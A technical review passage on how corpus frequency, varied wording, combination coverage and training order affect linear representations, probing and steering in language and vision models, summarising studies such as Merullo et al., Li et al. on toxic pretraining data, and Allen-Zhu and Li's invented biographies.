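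Individual estimates can be very poor. From the fact that Princess Diana is Prince William's mother, the method estimated that she was mentioned 5,826 times, but from the same fact about Prince Harry it estimated 131. The true count was 27,094. Predictions of how often a subject and object co-occur were barely better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality across relations. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to a particular fact, though it is fairly good for a whole relation. An earlier abstract of the work, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, described the signal as "weak but significant".

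### Why the link may not be causal

Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions because retraining these models with more or fewer mentions of chosen facts was too expensive. Their eight checkpoints help separate frequency from training time, but they come from the same run and cover the same 24 relations.

Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that make them linear. For example, the relation between a country and its largest city scored among the best. Countries are common in text, but they also take part in many other relations, so representing them well helps a model in many contexts. Merullo and colleagues also did not control for how facts were worded, although varied paraphrases can affect whether a model can extract a fact.

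The correlation fell to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and its outside colour. This may be partly because counting texts that contain both terms works less well for these relations. A text can teach a model what a historian does without containing both "historian" and "researching history", whereas a text that mentions France and Paris together often states the relation.

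Another possible explanation, which Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, is that linear representations of common concepts are easier to find. Averaging eight Jacobians gives a crude estimate that might miss a relation's usable linear map. However, the researchers found that the estimate works about as well from examples the model gets wrong as from those it gets right, so a rare relation doesn't score badly just because the model hasn't learned the examples.

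### A possible mechanism

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why linear maps for facts might exist. In older accounts, a network's weights act as a lookup table that matches each pair of subject and relation to an answer. With N subjects and R relations, such a table needs a number of weights proportional to N × R. The paper proposes that the subject's vector can contain the answers instead.

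In their construction, the vector for Miles Davis has one block of numbers that encodes "trumpet", another that encodes his birthplace, and so on for each relation. A small network of neurons then selects the block that the question asks about. In a simple version, a neuron receives a number x between 0 and 1 from one block and a signal g, which is 1 if the question concerns that block and 0 otherwise. It computes

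ReLU(x + g − 1)

The result is x when g is 1 and 0 when g is 0, so a block with g = 0 has no effect on the answer. Because each answer occupies a fixed part of the subject's vector, a single matrix can read it out for every subject, which would explain why linear relational embeddings work. The blocks need about R × log N dimensions in total, which grows very slowly as the number of subjects increases.

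Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on artificial facts to see whether they learn this arrangement. With 128 dimensions, a model could recall all 65,536 facts, which covered 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. A linear map recovered each answer almost perfectly from the subject's vector, even for subjects not used to fit the map. The researchers also froze the trained network and calculated subject vectors that encoded a new set of invented facts. The network answered many questions about these facts, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers.

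In a control experiment, the subject vectors stayed at their random starting values. Networks could still learn all the facts, although with 16 relations they needed at least 512 dimensions. Linear maps from the subject vectors performed at chance, so perfect recall doesn't require a linear representation of this kind. OLMo-7B's knowledge of constellations could depend on something closer to a lookup table, but this is only a guess.

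The theory doesn't yet explain the effect of frequency, because every artificial fact was equally common, and Ravfogel and colleagues list frequency among the factors they left out. Frequency may matter because features compete for space, which led the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to drop a feature much rarer than the rest. A language model might likewise give common relations their own space in the subject's vector and handle rare ones some other way.

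When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too small, the network's recall errors followed a pattern. At 48 dimensions, the network was right 59 percent of the time, and 84 percent of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. The researchers did not test whether rare facts would fail first.

Their training schedule also suggests that a thousand exposures are not always necessary. Training ran for at most 15,000 steps of 1,024 examples, so a network learning 65,536 facts saw each one at most about 234 times. However, these networks trained only on short statements of fact, while a language model has to learn such facts from ordinary prose, where they are scattered.

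The evidence from real language models is again correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five models to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's activations. On Wikipedia facts that three of the models could already answer correctly, the probes ranked the correct first token highest in the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Hernandez and colleagues had used Jacobians from a few examples and found no linear encoding of these output vectors. The difference adds to the suspicion that some relations appear nonlinear only because the method used to measure them is inadequate.

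### Adding toxic text to the corpus

A causal test requires changing the corpus. Li, Chen and colleagues did this for toxicity (abusive or hateful language) in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Developers usually filter out toxic text so that models don't reproduce it. Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on filtered text doesn't separate toxicity well from other concepts, which makes toxicity hard to suppress without damaging other abilities.

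They began with a toy transformer whose activations have only four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple sequence generators, each producing four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. The network therefore had twelve features to represent in four dimensions. They defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

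Each v is a feature direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Because of the absolute value, opposite directions count as fully entangled. Opposite pairs were often harmless in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but they matter for steering because pushing along one direction pushes against the other.

With N directions in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound limits how small the largest overlap can be:

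√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

Real vectors can reach this bound only if there are at most M(M + 1)/2 of them, which is ten in four dimensions, so the true minimum for twelve is a little higher. The trained networks' features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above that minimum.

Li and colleagues then varied how much data one of the generators contributed, training ten networks for each amount. When the generator's sequences were rare, its features were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement fell sharply as the data increased, and approached the average for the other features. This shows that rarity increased entanglement, but not that making a feature more common than the rest would separate it further. The directions also came from probes, which return a direction even for a feature that the network barely represents, so some of the high entanglement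 could mean that the rare features were missing from the network.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models on a constant amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in five-point steps. They trained two models at each level, with different random seeds.

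They then fitted a linear probe to every attention head, using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained on none, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The model trained on 4chan data also had more highly accurate heads, which may matter more than the average because their steering method acts only on the best heads.

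That method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of selected attention heads along a chosen direction while the model generates text. Li and colleagues used it on 30 heads to steer the model away from toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, assigned by an automatic rating service. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are prompt sets, and loss on ordinary web text measures damage to general ability.

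| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
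| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model under strong steering, with far less damage. The advantage is less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity at a similar loss.

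The benefit also appeared after direct preference optimisation, a common form of further training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with 10 percent 4chan data then scored 27.45 on ToxiGen, against 38.86 for the model with none. The difference was much smaller after fine-tuning on example conversations, at 37.62 against 39.27.

### How far the toxicity result supports the theory

Li and colleagues infer that increasing the amount of toxic text in the pretraining data gave the model a less entangled representation of toxicity, and that this made the model easier to steer. But they measured entanglement only in the toy network. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can rise for other reasons. For example, it could rise because a feature became stronger, even if the feature still overlapped with others just as much.

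The steering results contain some evidence against the inference that adding 4chan data made toxicity less entangled with other concepts. If it had, steering should raise the loss less in the model with 10 percent 4chan data than in the clean model. It raised the loss more, by 0.23 compared with 0.12 at medium strength and by 0.61 compared with 0.28 at full strength. This isn't decisive, because the same setting may push activations further in one model than in the other. But the better trade-off under weak steering could come from a larger effect on toxicity, with no reduction in overlap.

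The models' ability to recognise toxic statements kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose to 25 percent, while steering worked best at about 10 percent and then got worse. Li and colleagues compared head probes only at 0 and 25 percent, so they did not measure probe accuracy at the level where steering worked best.

The amount of training data is also a confound. Adding 4chan text while keeping the amount of C4 constant increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, or by 28 percent. Li and colleagues repeated a general-knowledge test on checkpoints matched for training tokens and found little difference, but they did not repeat the probes or steering this way. 4chan also differs from C4 in style and subject matter, so some of the gain might come from training on more informal conversation.

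Adding the same number of non-toxic forum posts would be a useful control. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison, but with text removed. Dropping all toxic sentences from a small corpus significantly reduced the bias of models trained on it. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much. The comparison separates the effect of toxicity from the effect of a smaller corpus, but it measured bias in the models' behaviour and did not examine their representations.

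Another result suggests that a concept's frequency may have little effect on probes once the concept is common. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed a probe to identify medical text. They trained one pair of small language models on educational web pages and another on a mixture with half its tokens from medical research papers. With the added medical text, the probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on text resembling the probe's training data. On web pages alone, it fell from 0.880 to 0.877. Using larger models made more difference than adding medical text.

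### What filtered models still represent

Li and colleagues' result could suggest that filtering a subject out of the corpus makes a model harder to understand and control, but this seems to depend heavily on the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered out text about aspects of biology that could help someone cause harm. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase, but all the models trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. The filtered models knew much less about the target subjects, with no visible loss of other abilities, and still resisted relearning after 300 million tokens of further training on related text. However, they could use such information when a prompt supplied it.

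O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as apparently more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data while keeping related biology, filtering either single tokens or whole documents, and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, the more thorough form of token filtering reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of more than 7,000. But linear probes could separate medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered model,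 and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that probes were less accurate when the training data contained less toxic text. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the probes' tasks. Medical text is unfamiliar to a model trained without it, so a probe only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar tokens. Toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words that appear often in other contexts in the training data, so a probe can't identify them by their unfamiliarity.

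They tested this by using probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, two subjects the filter had removed, and the filtered models did poorly. A researcher who found the "medicine" direction in such a model could easily misread it, because it might respond just as strongly to any other subject missing from the corpus. Running the probe on text from a second filtered subject would show whether it responds to that subject too.

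The same ambiguity affects control. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Recognising the subject as unfamiliar was enough for these refusals, but it wouldn't be enough if a policy treated two missing subjects differently.

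Models can also learn a concept from other text after direct examples are filtered out. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a training corpus, and models still learned to accept it, apparently from related constructions. *Under the Influence* (2026) contrasts such results with an experiment that inserted invented words into the training data, in which models learned a word's grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Either models can learn some constructions from related evidence, or the filters missed a few direct examples.

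Image generators show a similar effect. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, even when four separate judges had to agree that every training image was safe. The models probably do this by combining safe elements into unsafe pictures, which no filter that judges images one at a time can prevent.

None of these filtering studies measured superposition or entanglement, and O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined how missing knowledge is reflected in a model's internals. Their released models share an architecture and training length and differ mainly in the filtered text, so researchers could use them to test whether the correlation Merullo and colleagues found is causal. They could choose biological relations whose co-occurrence counts fall from above a thousand in the full corpus to well below that in the filtered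 one, then fit linear relational embeddings in the models trained on each. If frequency is the cause, causality scores should fall for those relations and stay the same for relations the filter did not affect.

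## Varied wording and varied combinations

Merullo and colleagues counted how often a corpus mentions a fact, but not how many ways it words the fact. A corpus could repeat one sentence about Miles Davis playing the trumpet a thousand times or state the fact in a thousand different sentences, and the count would be the same. In controlled experiments, models store a fact differently in these two cases, and a linear probe can often find it only when the wording varies.

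### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created profiles of 100,000 fictional people. Each profile had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. They chose the first five independently at random, and the city of work was always the location of the employer's headquarters. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, each drawn from about 50 templates. The first sentence gave the person's full name, and the others used a pronoun.

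They trained language models with 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies, making about 540 passes through them. The models learned to recite the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised.

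When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, it answered 96.6 percent correctly. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, so each fact appeared no more often in the second model's training. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed even after 1,350 passes through the unvaried biographies.

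### Two ways of probing for a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to find out where the models keep this information. The first, position probing, works as follows.

1. Freeze the trained model and feed it a biography.
2. Stop at six places, each just before the text first mentions one of the attributes. One stop might come after "She had a professional role at".
3. At each stop, take the activations of the final layer and fit a linear classifier to predict each of the six attributes, including those the text hasn't reached yet.

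At the first probed position, the model has read only the name and a few words of the opening sentence. If a classifier can already predict the employer there, the model must have retrieved it from the name. The probes also make a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call them "nearly linear". Because this adjustment helps the probes fit the data, a failure is more convincing than it would be with a purely linear probe, though a success is slightly less convincing.

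The table compares the share of questions answered correctly with the accuracy of two probes at the first stop. All figures are percentages. Always guessing the most common answer would score 2.5 for birthplace and 1.5 for employer.

| Biographies of each person | Questions | Birthplace probe | Employer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7 | 5.9 | about 2 |
| One, shuffled once | 4.4 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
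| Five wordings, fixed order | 41 | 44.6 | 5.5 |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70 | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 | 100 | 99.9 |

The probe scores in the second row look too high for a model that answers so few questions, mostly because of the shuffling. In one biography out of six, the employer is the first attribute mentioned, so the probe succeeds because the model is about to name it. That alone would give a score of about 18 percent, even if the model could infer nothing from the name.

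The second method, query probing, avoids this problem. The model receives only the person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, and a linear classifier predicts the person's attributes from the final activations at the end marker. Across the different versions of the biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely followed the share of questions the models answered correctly. Query probing also compares models more fairly, because they all receive the same input, whereas position probing tests each model on its own style of biography.

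### Why a memorised fact can be missing from the name

A model that can recite Anya's biography must have stored her employer in its weights. But during training, it only had to predict the employer after reading everything before it in the biography. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birthplaces make about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so a birth date and birthplace are nearly always enough to identify one person. The model can therefore predict the employer from "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied at MIT" without using her name.

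If the question gives only the name, most of those cues are missing. Someone inspecting the activations at the name would conclude that the model hasn't learned where Anya works. Fine-tuning on questions about other people didn't fix this, because it taught the model what the questions mean without getting it to encode each person's facts at the name.

Shuffling removes the shortcut because the employer follows different attributes in different biographies, and sometimes follows only the name, so the name is the only cue that is always present. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helps. When each person had one biography in a fixed order, this repetition raised the birthplace probe's score at the first stop from 5.9 to 52.1 percent.

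Two further results support this explanation. In the unvaried biographies, the birth date always came straight after the name, and the model correctly answered 33 percent of questions about birth dates, compared with an average of about 5 percent for the other five attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li also wrote biographies that kept some attributes in fixed pairs, such as the university followed by the field of study, but varied the order of the pairs. The probes became much better at predicting the second attribute of a pair once the first had appeared.

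Reading in both directions doesn't remove the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to fill in missing words using the text on either side, and it did well only on questions about birth dates and fields of study. For a birthplace such as "Bellevue, WA", each word is a good clue to the other, so connecting either one to the person improved the model's predictions less.

### Varied text about other people

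A fact can become readable even if its own wording never varies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied and shuffled biographies each. The original people still had one shuffled biography each, and the fine-tuning questions concerned only the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, and the probes also recovered these people's attributes from their names more accurately.

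The model apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to connect facts to names, and then did so for everyone. The added text had to be similar, since adding Wikipedia articles and books did not have the same effect. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. So the readability of a fact depends partly on the rest of the corpus, not only on how many paraphrases of that fact it contains.

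Adding questions to the pretraining data also helped. A model trained on the unvaried biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), which used 10,000 invented people, likewise concludes that mixed training teaches knowledge, while training in two stages encourages memorisation.

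### Later evidence on varied wording

Later work mostly supports the finding. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for acquiring knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, reproduced the effect in transformers with only four layers and 32 dimensions. They inserted a two-token fact into each sequence of random filler tokens, which followed one of ten templates, and varied how many templates each fact appeared in.

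Models took longer to learn facts that appeared in many templates, so a moderate amount of variety worked best when training was short. With longer training, the models with the most varied data did best. In some versions of the task, models trained on each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained.

Behnia and colleagues traced this failure to the vectors the model uses to read and predict tokens. They took both sets of vectors from a model trained on varied data and trained the rest of the network on the unvaried data. This improved recall in new templates, whereas replacing only one set did not. The network could therefore learn the general solution from unvaried text, but ordinary training didn't find it.

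Some rewriting adds little variety. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compared several ways of generating training text from source documents and found that the more effective ones generally produced more varied text. Plain paraphrases of a document were very similar to one another. Generated questions and answers covered more of the content than the paper's own method but taught models less. The paper's hypothesis is that variety explains this, but the methods also differ in other ways.

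Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general need for varied wording, in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They trained eight existing language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to memorise invented facts in a single fixed form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned the models for one pass on 50 of the facts, using one ordinary prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". In the model they studied most closely, average accuracy on ten other prompts rose from 36 to 76 percent. More repetition during memorisation made the fine-tuning work better.

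This conflicts with the claim that unvaried text always prevents a model from retrieving facts, but it fits the explanation from the biographies. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name and the relation come before the answer, so the model has no other attributes to rely on. These models had also already been trained on a lot of varied text about real people, which may have had the same effect as the celebrity biographies. Repetition seems to cause problems mainly when the same additional clues always appear around a fact.

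### Colours, shapes and unseen combinations

Similarly, if every red object in an image dataset is a square, a network can label objects red by recognising squares. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied how many combinations of two concepts a network must be trained on before it separates them.

In their framework, two concepts such as colour and shape have n values each, which gives n² combinations. Each value appears in k combinations during training, so training covers nk combinations, and the researchers test the network on the rest. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, training covers eight of the 16 combinations. The images also vary in other ways, such as position or background. Most experiments trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to predict the value of both concepts.

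With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen and much worse on the others. On coloured handwritten digits, for instance, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percent. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one concept, which suggests that the networks were relying on whichever concept was easier to recognise.

Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of images fourfold without adding new combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 percent lower than on seen ones. But this test used k = 1, so each colour came with exactly one shape. If the labels "red" and "square" always appear together, a network cannot learn which label refers to which property, however many images it sees.

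Two other results are more informative. On photographs of real objects, adding images still didn't help when each value appeared in two combinations. Networks trained on 60,000 coloured digits were 66 percent accurate on unseen combinations when the training data covered 40 percent of the combinations, and 95 percent accurate when it covered 80 percent. The number of images was the same, so the gain came from coverage.

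### Three phases

As coverage increased, the networks' internal representations changed too. Uselis and colleagues measured this in two ways. They first fitted linear probes on images of every combination, to test whether the activations contained each concept at all. They then tested for linear factorisation, which means that the activations for a red square are the sum of one vector for red and one for square:

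f(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square)

The vector for red has to be the same whatever the shape. R² is the share of the variance in the activations that sums of such vectors explain.

| Combinations seen in training | Probe accuracy | Linear factorisation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little or none | Near chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Begins to appear | 60–80% |
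| Over 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8 | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the first phase, the networks learn spurious features that don't identify the concepts reliably. In the second, a linear probe can identify each colour and shape, but their representations don't combine by addition. The direction that distinguishes red from blue may differ between squares and circles. In the third, the representation is close to the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, which are almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1.

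A probe fitted on all combinations has perfect accuracy in both the second and third phases, so its accuracy can't show whether a direction found with one set of shapes will also work with others.

### Why two combinations per value can be enough

When a representation is additive, a few examples determine how it encodes the rest. In the grid below, two units represent three colours and three shapes. The training images cover six of the nine combinations, leaving out the three marked "unseen".

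| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | unseen |
| Green | unseen | (4, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Blue | (5, 7) | unseen | (8, 4) |

To predict the activations for a red triangle, start with the red circle, subtract the green circle and add the green triangle:

(3, 3) − (4, 4) + (6, 2) = (5, 1)

This works because the circle and the green cancel out, leaving red plus triangle. The same method gives (3, 5) for a green square and (6, 6) for a blue circle.

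A classifier fitted to the six seen combinations also works on the other three. The sum of the two units is 6 for red, 8 for green and 12 for blue, whatever the shape. The first unit minus the second is −2 for a square, 0 for a circle and 4 for a triangle. For the predicted red triangle, the sum is 6 and the difference is 4, so the classifier identifies both concepts correctly.

Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough in general, under two main conditions. One is that the vectors for the different values are as independent as possible, so that none equals a mixture of the others. The small grid doesn't meet this condition but works because its values happen to lie in order along two lines. Uselis and colleagues also note that the condition can't be met when there are too many values for the number of dimensions in the space.

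The other condition is that a chain of shared colours and shapes links every value in the training data to every other, as it does in the grid. Suppose instead that there are four colours and four shapes, and that red and green appear only as squares and circles, while blue and yellow appear only as triangles and stars. Each value still appears in two combinations, but no chain connects red with triangles, so the prediction is impossible. The training sets that Uselis and colleagues used always form a single chain.

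The proof also assumes that the network's representation is already additive, even for combinations absent from its training data. Given such a representation, two combinations per value are enough to fit a classifier on top, but in the experiments they were far from enough for the networks to learn an additive representation.

### DINO and CLIP

Large pretrained models have seen many kinds of images, so their representations might already be additive. Uselis and colleagues tested DINO models, which learn from images without captions, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They estimated a vector for each value from two combinations, much as in the worked example, and used these vectors to classify unseen combinations.

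In every dataset, the best model was over 90 percent accurate on at least one concept, but no model was accurate on every concept. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape, size and orientation.

Ordinary classifiers fitted to the models' activations also needed training examples that covered many combinations of concepts. On a dataset of abstract coloured shapes, a linear probe on the large DINO model identified the concepts in unseen combinations 68 percent of the time after training on a quarter of the combinations, and 86 percent of the time after training on 93 percent of them. For CLIP, the figures were 61 and 76 percent. Pretraining therefore gave these models a partly additive representation and reduced, but did not remove, the need for varied examples.

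### When additive structure is necessary

Additive structure makes it possible for a network to generalise to new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, show that it is also necessary under certain assumptions. They consider a fixed network with a linear classifier on top and impose three requirements.

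- Divisibility: the classifier has a region of activation space for every combination of values.
- Transferability: a classifier trained on any permitted subset of the combinations is correct on all of them.
- Stability: training on a different permitted subset leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

The theorem covers binary concepts and classifiers trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The permitted subsets can be all those containing just over half the combinations, or sets made up of one combination and every combination that differs from it in a single concept. With three concepts, there are eight combinations, so subsets of the first kind have five members and those of the second have four.

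If all this holds, the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the change from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from square to circle. This is because gradient descent finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. For the colour boundary to stay the same whichever subset the classifier learns from, all the training images must be equally far from it. Changing the shape can then only move an image parallel to the colour boundary, while changing the colour moves it straight across. The paper also proves the converse in the same setting, so a representation with these two properties is sufficient for generalisation.

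The theorem depends heavily on stability. Without that assumption, a linear classifier can perfectly separate representations that are far from additive, and the 2026 paper constructs examples with R² as low as 0.32. Real classifiers change at least slightly when their training data change, so "requires" in the title applies to an ideal that existing models only approach. The theorem also assumes a fixed network, so it doesn't predict how much coverage a network would need in training to become additive.

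The same paper found that additive sums explained about 40 to 60 percent of the variance relevant to the concepts in CLIP, DINO and similar pretrained models, compared with 12 to 42 percent in a network with random weights. Models in which the sums explained more of this variance were also better at recognising unseen combinations. This is a correlation between existing models that differ in size, data and training method, so additive structure may not be the cause of the better recognition.

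The average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in the random network. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so the concepts still overlap more than they would by chance.

### Additive structure and single neurons

An additive representation with perpendicular concepts can still consist entirely of polysemantic units. Both units in the worked example respond to colour and shape, as in the rotated layout from the first section. Undoing the rotation would not change R² or the angles between directions. The theorem therefore makes no prediction about individual neurons. Aligning concepts with neurons requires other conditions, such as the energy penalties and range of combinations in Dorrell and colleagues' theorem.

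Additive structure allows a much shorter description in terms of directions. One of the datasets in the 2026 paper has six concepts with between three and ten values each, which makes 180,000 combinations. If the representation is additive, 49 vectors describe them all. A change from red to blue found in squares should also work for triangles, which is useful for steering. But these studies tested classification and did not intervene on the directions.

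The theory also implies a limit on superposition. To read every concept correctly in every combination, a network needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, although additional values of the same concept don't require more. Superposition can use fewer dimensions only because misreading combinations that rarely occur does little harm to the network's performance. Those mistakes would do more harm if concepts combined freely in the data.

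Adding the representations of individual properties can't always distinguish images that contain several objects. A red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle share the same four properties (red, blue, square and circle), so a plain sum represents both scenes identically. The experiments that trained networks from scratch used images with one main object, and the 2026 paper notes that its framework doesn't capture which property belongs to which object.

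### How many combinations real data contain

Real datasets cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations than the datasets that produced additive networks in these experiments. Uselis and colleagues examined which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Most of the possible pairs never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. Collecting more images can't cover every combination. A thousand objects, a thousand properties and a thousand settings make a billion combinations, more than twice the number of images in the collection.

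These gaps exist partly because the counts come from captions. People seldom write "green grass" under a picture of a lawn, so the images contain combinations that the text leaves out. Many of the combinations missing from the captions, such as "electric cheese", are also ones that a model will hardly ever need.

The 75 percent threshold may not apply to data of this kind. When Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values while keeping the number of combinations per value fixed, accuracy on unseen combinations improved, even though training covered a smaller share of the possible combinations. With many colours, learning a separate rule for each pair of colour and shape becomes harder than learning colour and shape independently. This may be why CLIP is partly additive despite such sparse coverage. All the experiments used images, so the coverage a language model would need is still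 unknown.

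## The order of training data, and symbolic data before language

A developer can also keep the contents of a corpus fixed and change when the model trains on each part. Developers usually shuffle the corpus so that the mixture stays roughly the same throughout training. A curriculum instead sets a deliberate order or changes the mixture during training. These choices could affect how a network organises what it learns, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. For example, a network might build one mechanism for two tasks if it learns them together, but separate mechanisms if it learns one first.

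### Two copying tasks

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested this with two conflicting tasks. Each input contains four solved examples and an unsolved query, each a string of five symbols. The answer is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task, so the answer to "jaegm" is "j" in one and "m" in the other. The input has no task label, so the network has to infer the task from the solved examples.

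The networks were two-layer transformers. One group of 100 trained on an equal mixture of the two tasks throughout. The other 100 started with 90 percent copy-last and 10 percent copy-first, and the mixture shifted gradually to 50:50. All 100 networks in the second group learned to solve new examples of both tasks, compared with 22 in the balanced group. The other 78 learned that the answer was either the first or the last symbol, but not how to tell which. They reduced their training loss further by memorising the 20,000 training sequences.

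Memorisation doesn't fully explain the difference. When Bruijns and colleagues generated new sequences for every pass, which made memorising useless, 19 of 20 networks still learned both tasks from the shifting mixture, while none of 20 did from the balanced one.

### Separate and shared circuits

Bruijns and colleagues then examined where the networks solve each task, excluding the balanced networks that had failed to learn both. They first ablated the second layer's attention block by replacing its output with the average output. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

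| Training mixture | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

After the shifting mixture, only copy-first depends on this attention block. After the balanced mixture, both tasks do.

Activation patching gives a finer picture. It inserts an activation recorded on one input into the network's run on another, to test whether that activation carries the information behind the answer. Here the researchers took a sequence from one task and made a corrupted copy, in which the solved examples followed the other task's rule. The network then gave the other task's answer. They restored one activation at a time from the original run and measured how much of the accuracy came back:

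recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (original accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

If accuracy is 100 percent on the original, 4 percent on the corrupted copy and 76 percent after patching, recovery is (76 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 75 percent.

An attention head compares its current position with "keys" from earlier positions to determine which positions to read "values" from. The feed-forward block is the layer of neurons that follows. The table shows the percent recovery from restoring each of these in the second layer.

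| Restored activation | Shifting, copy-first | Shifting, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Attention values | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Feed-forward input | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

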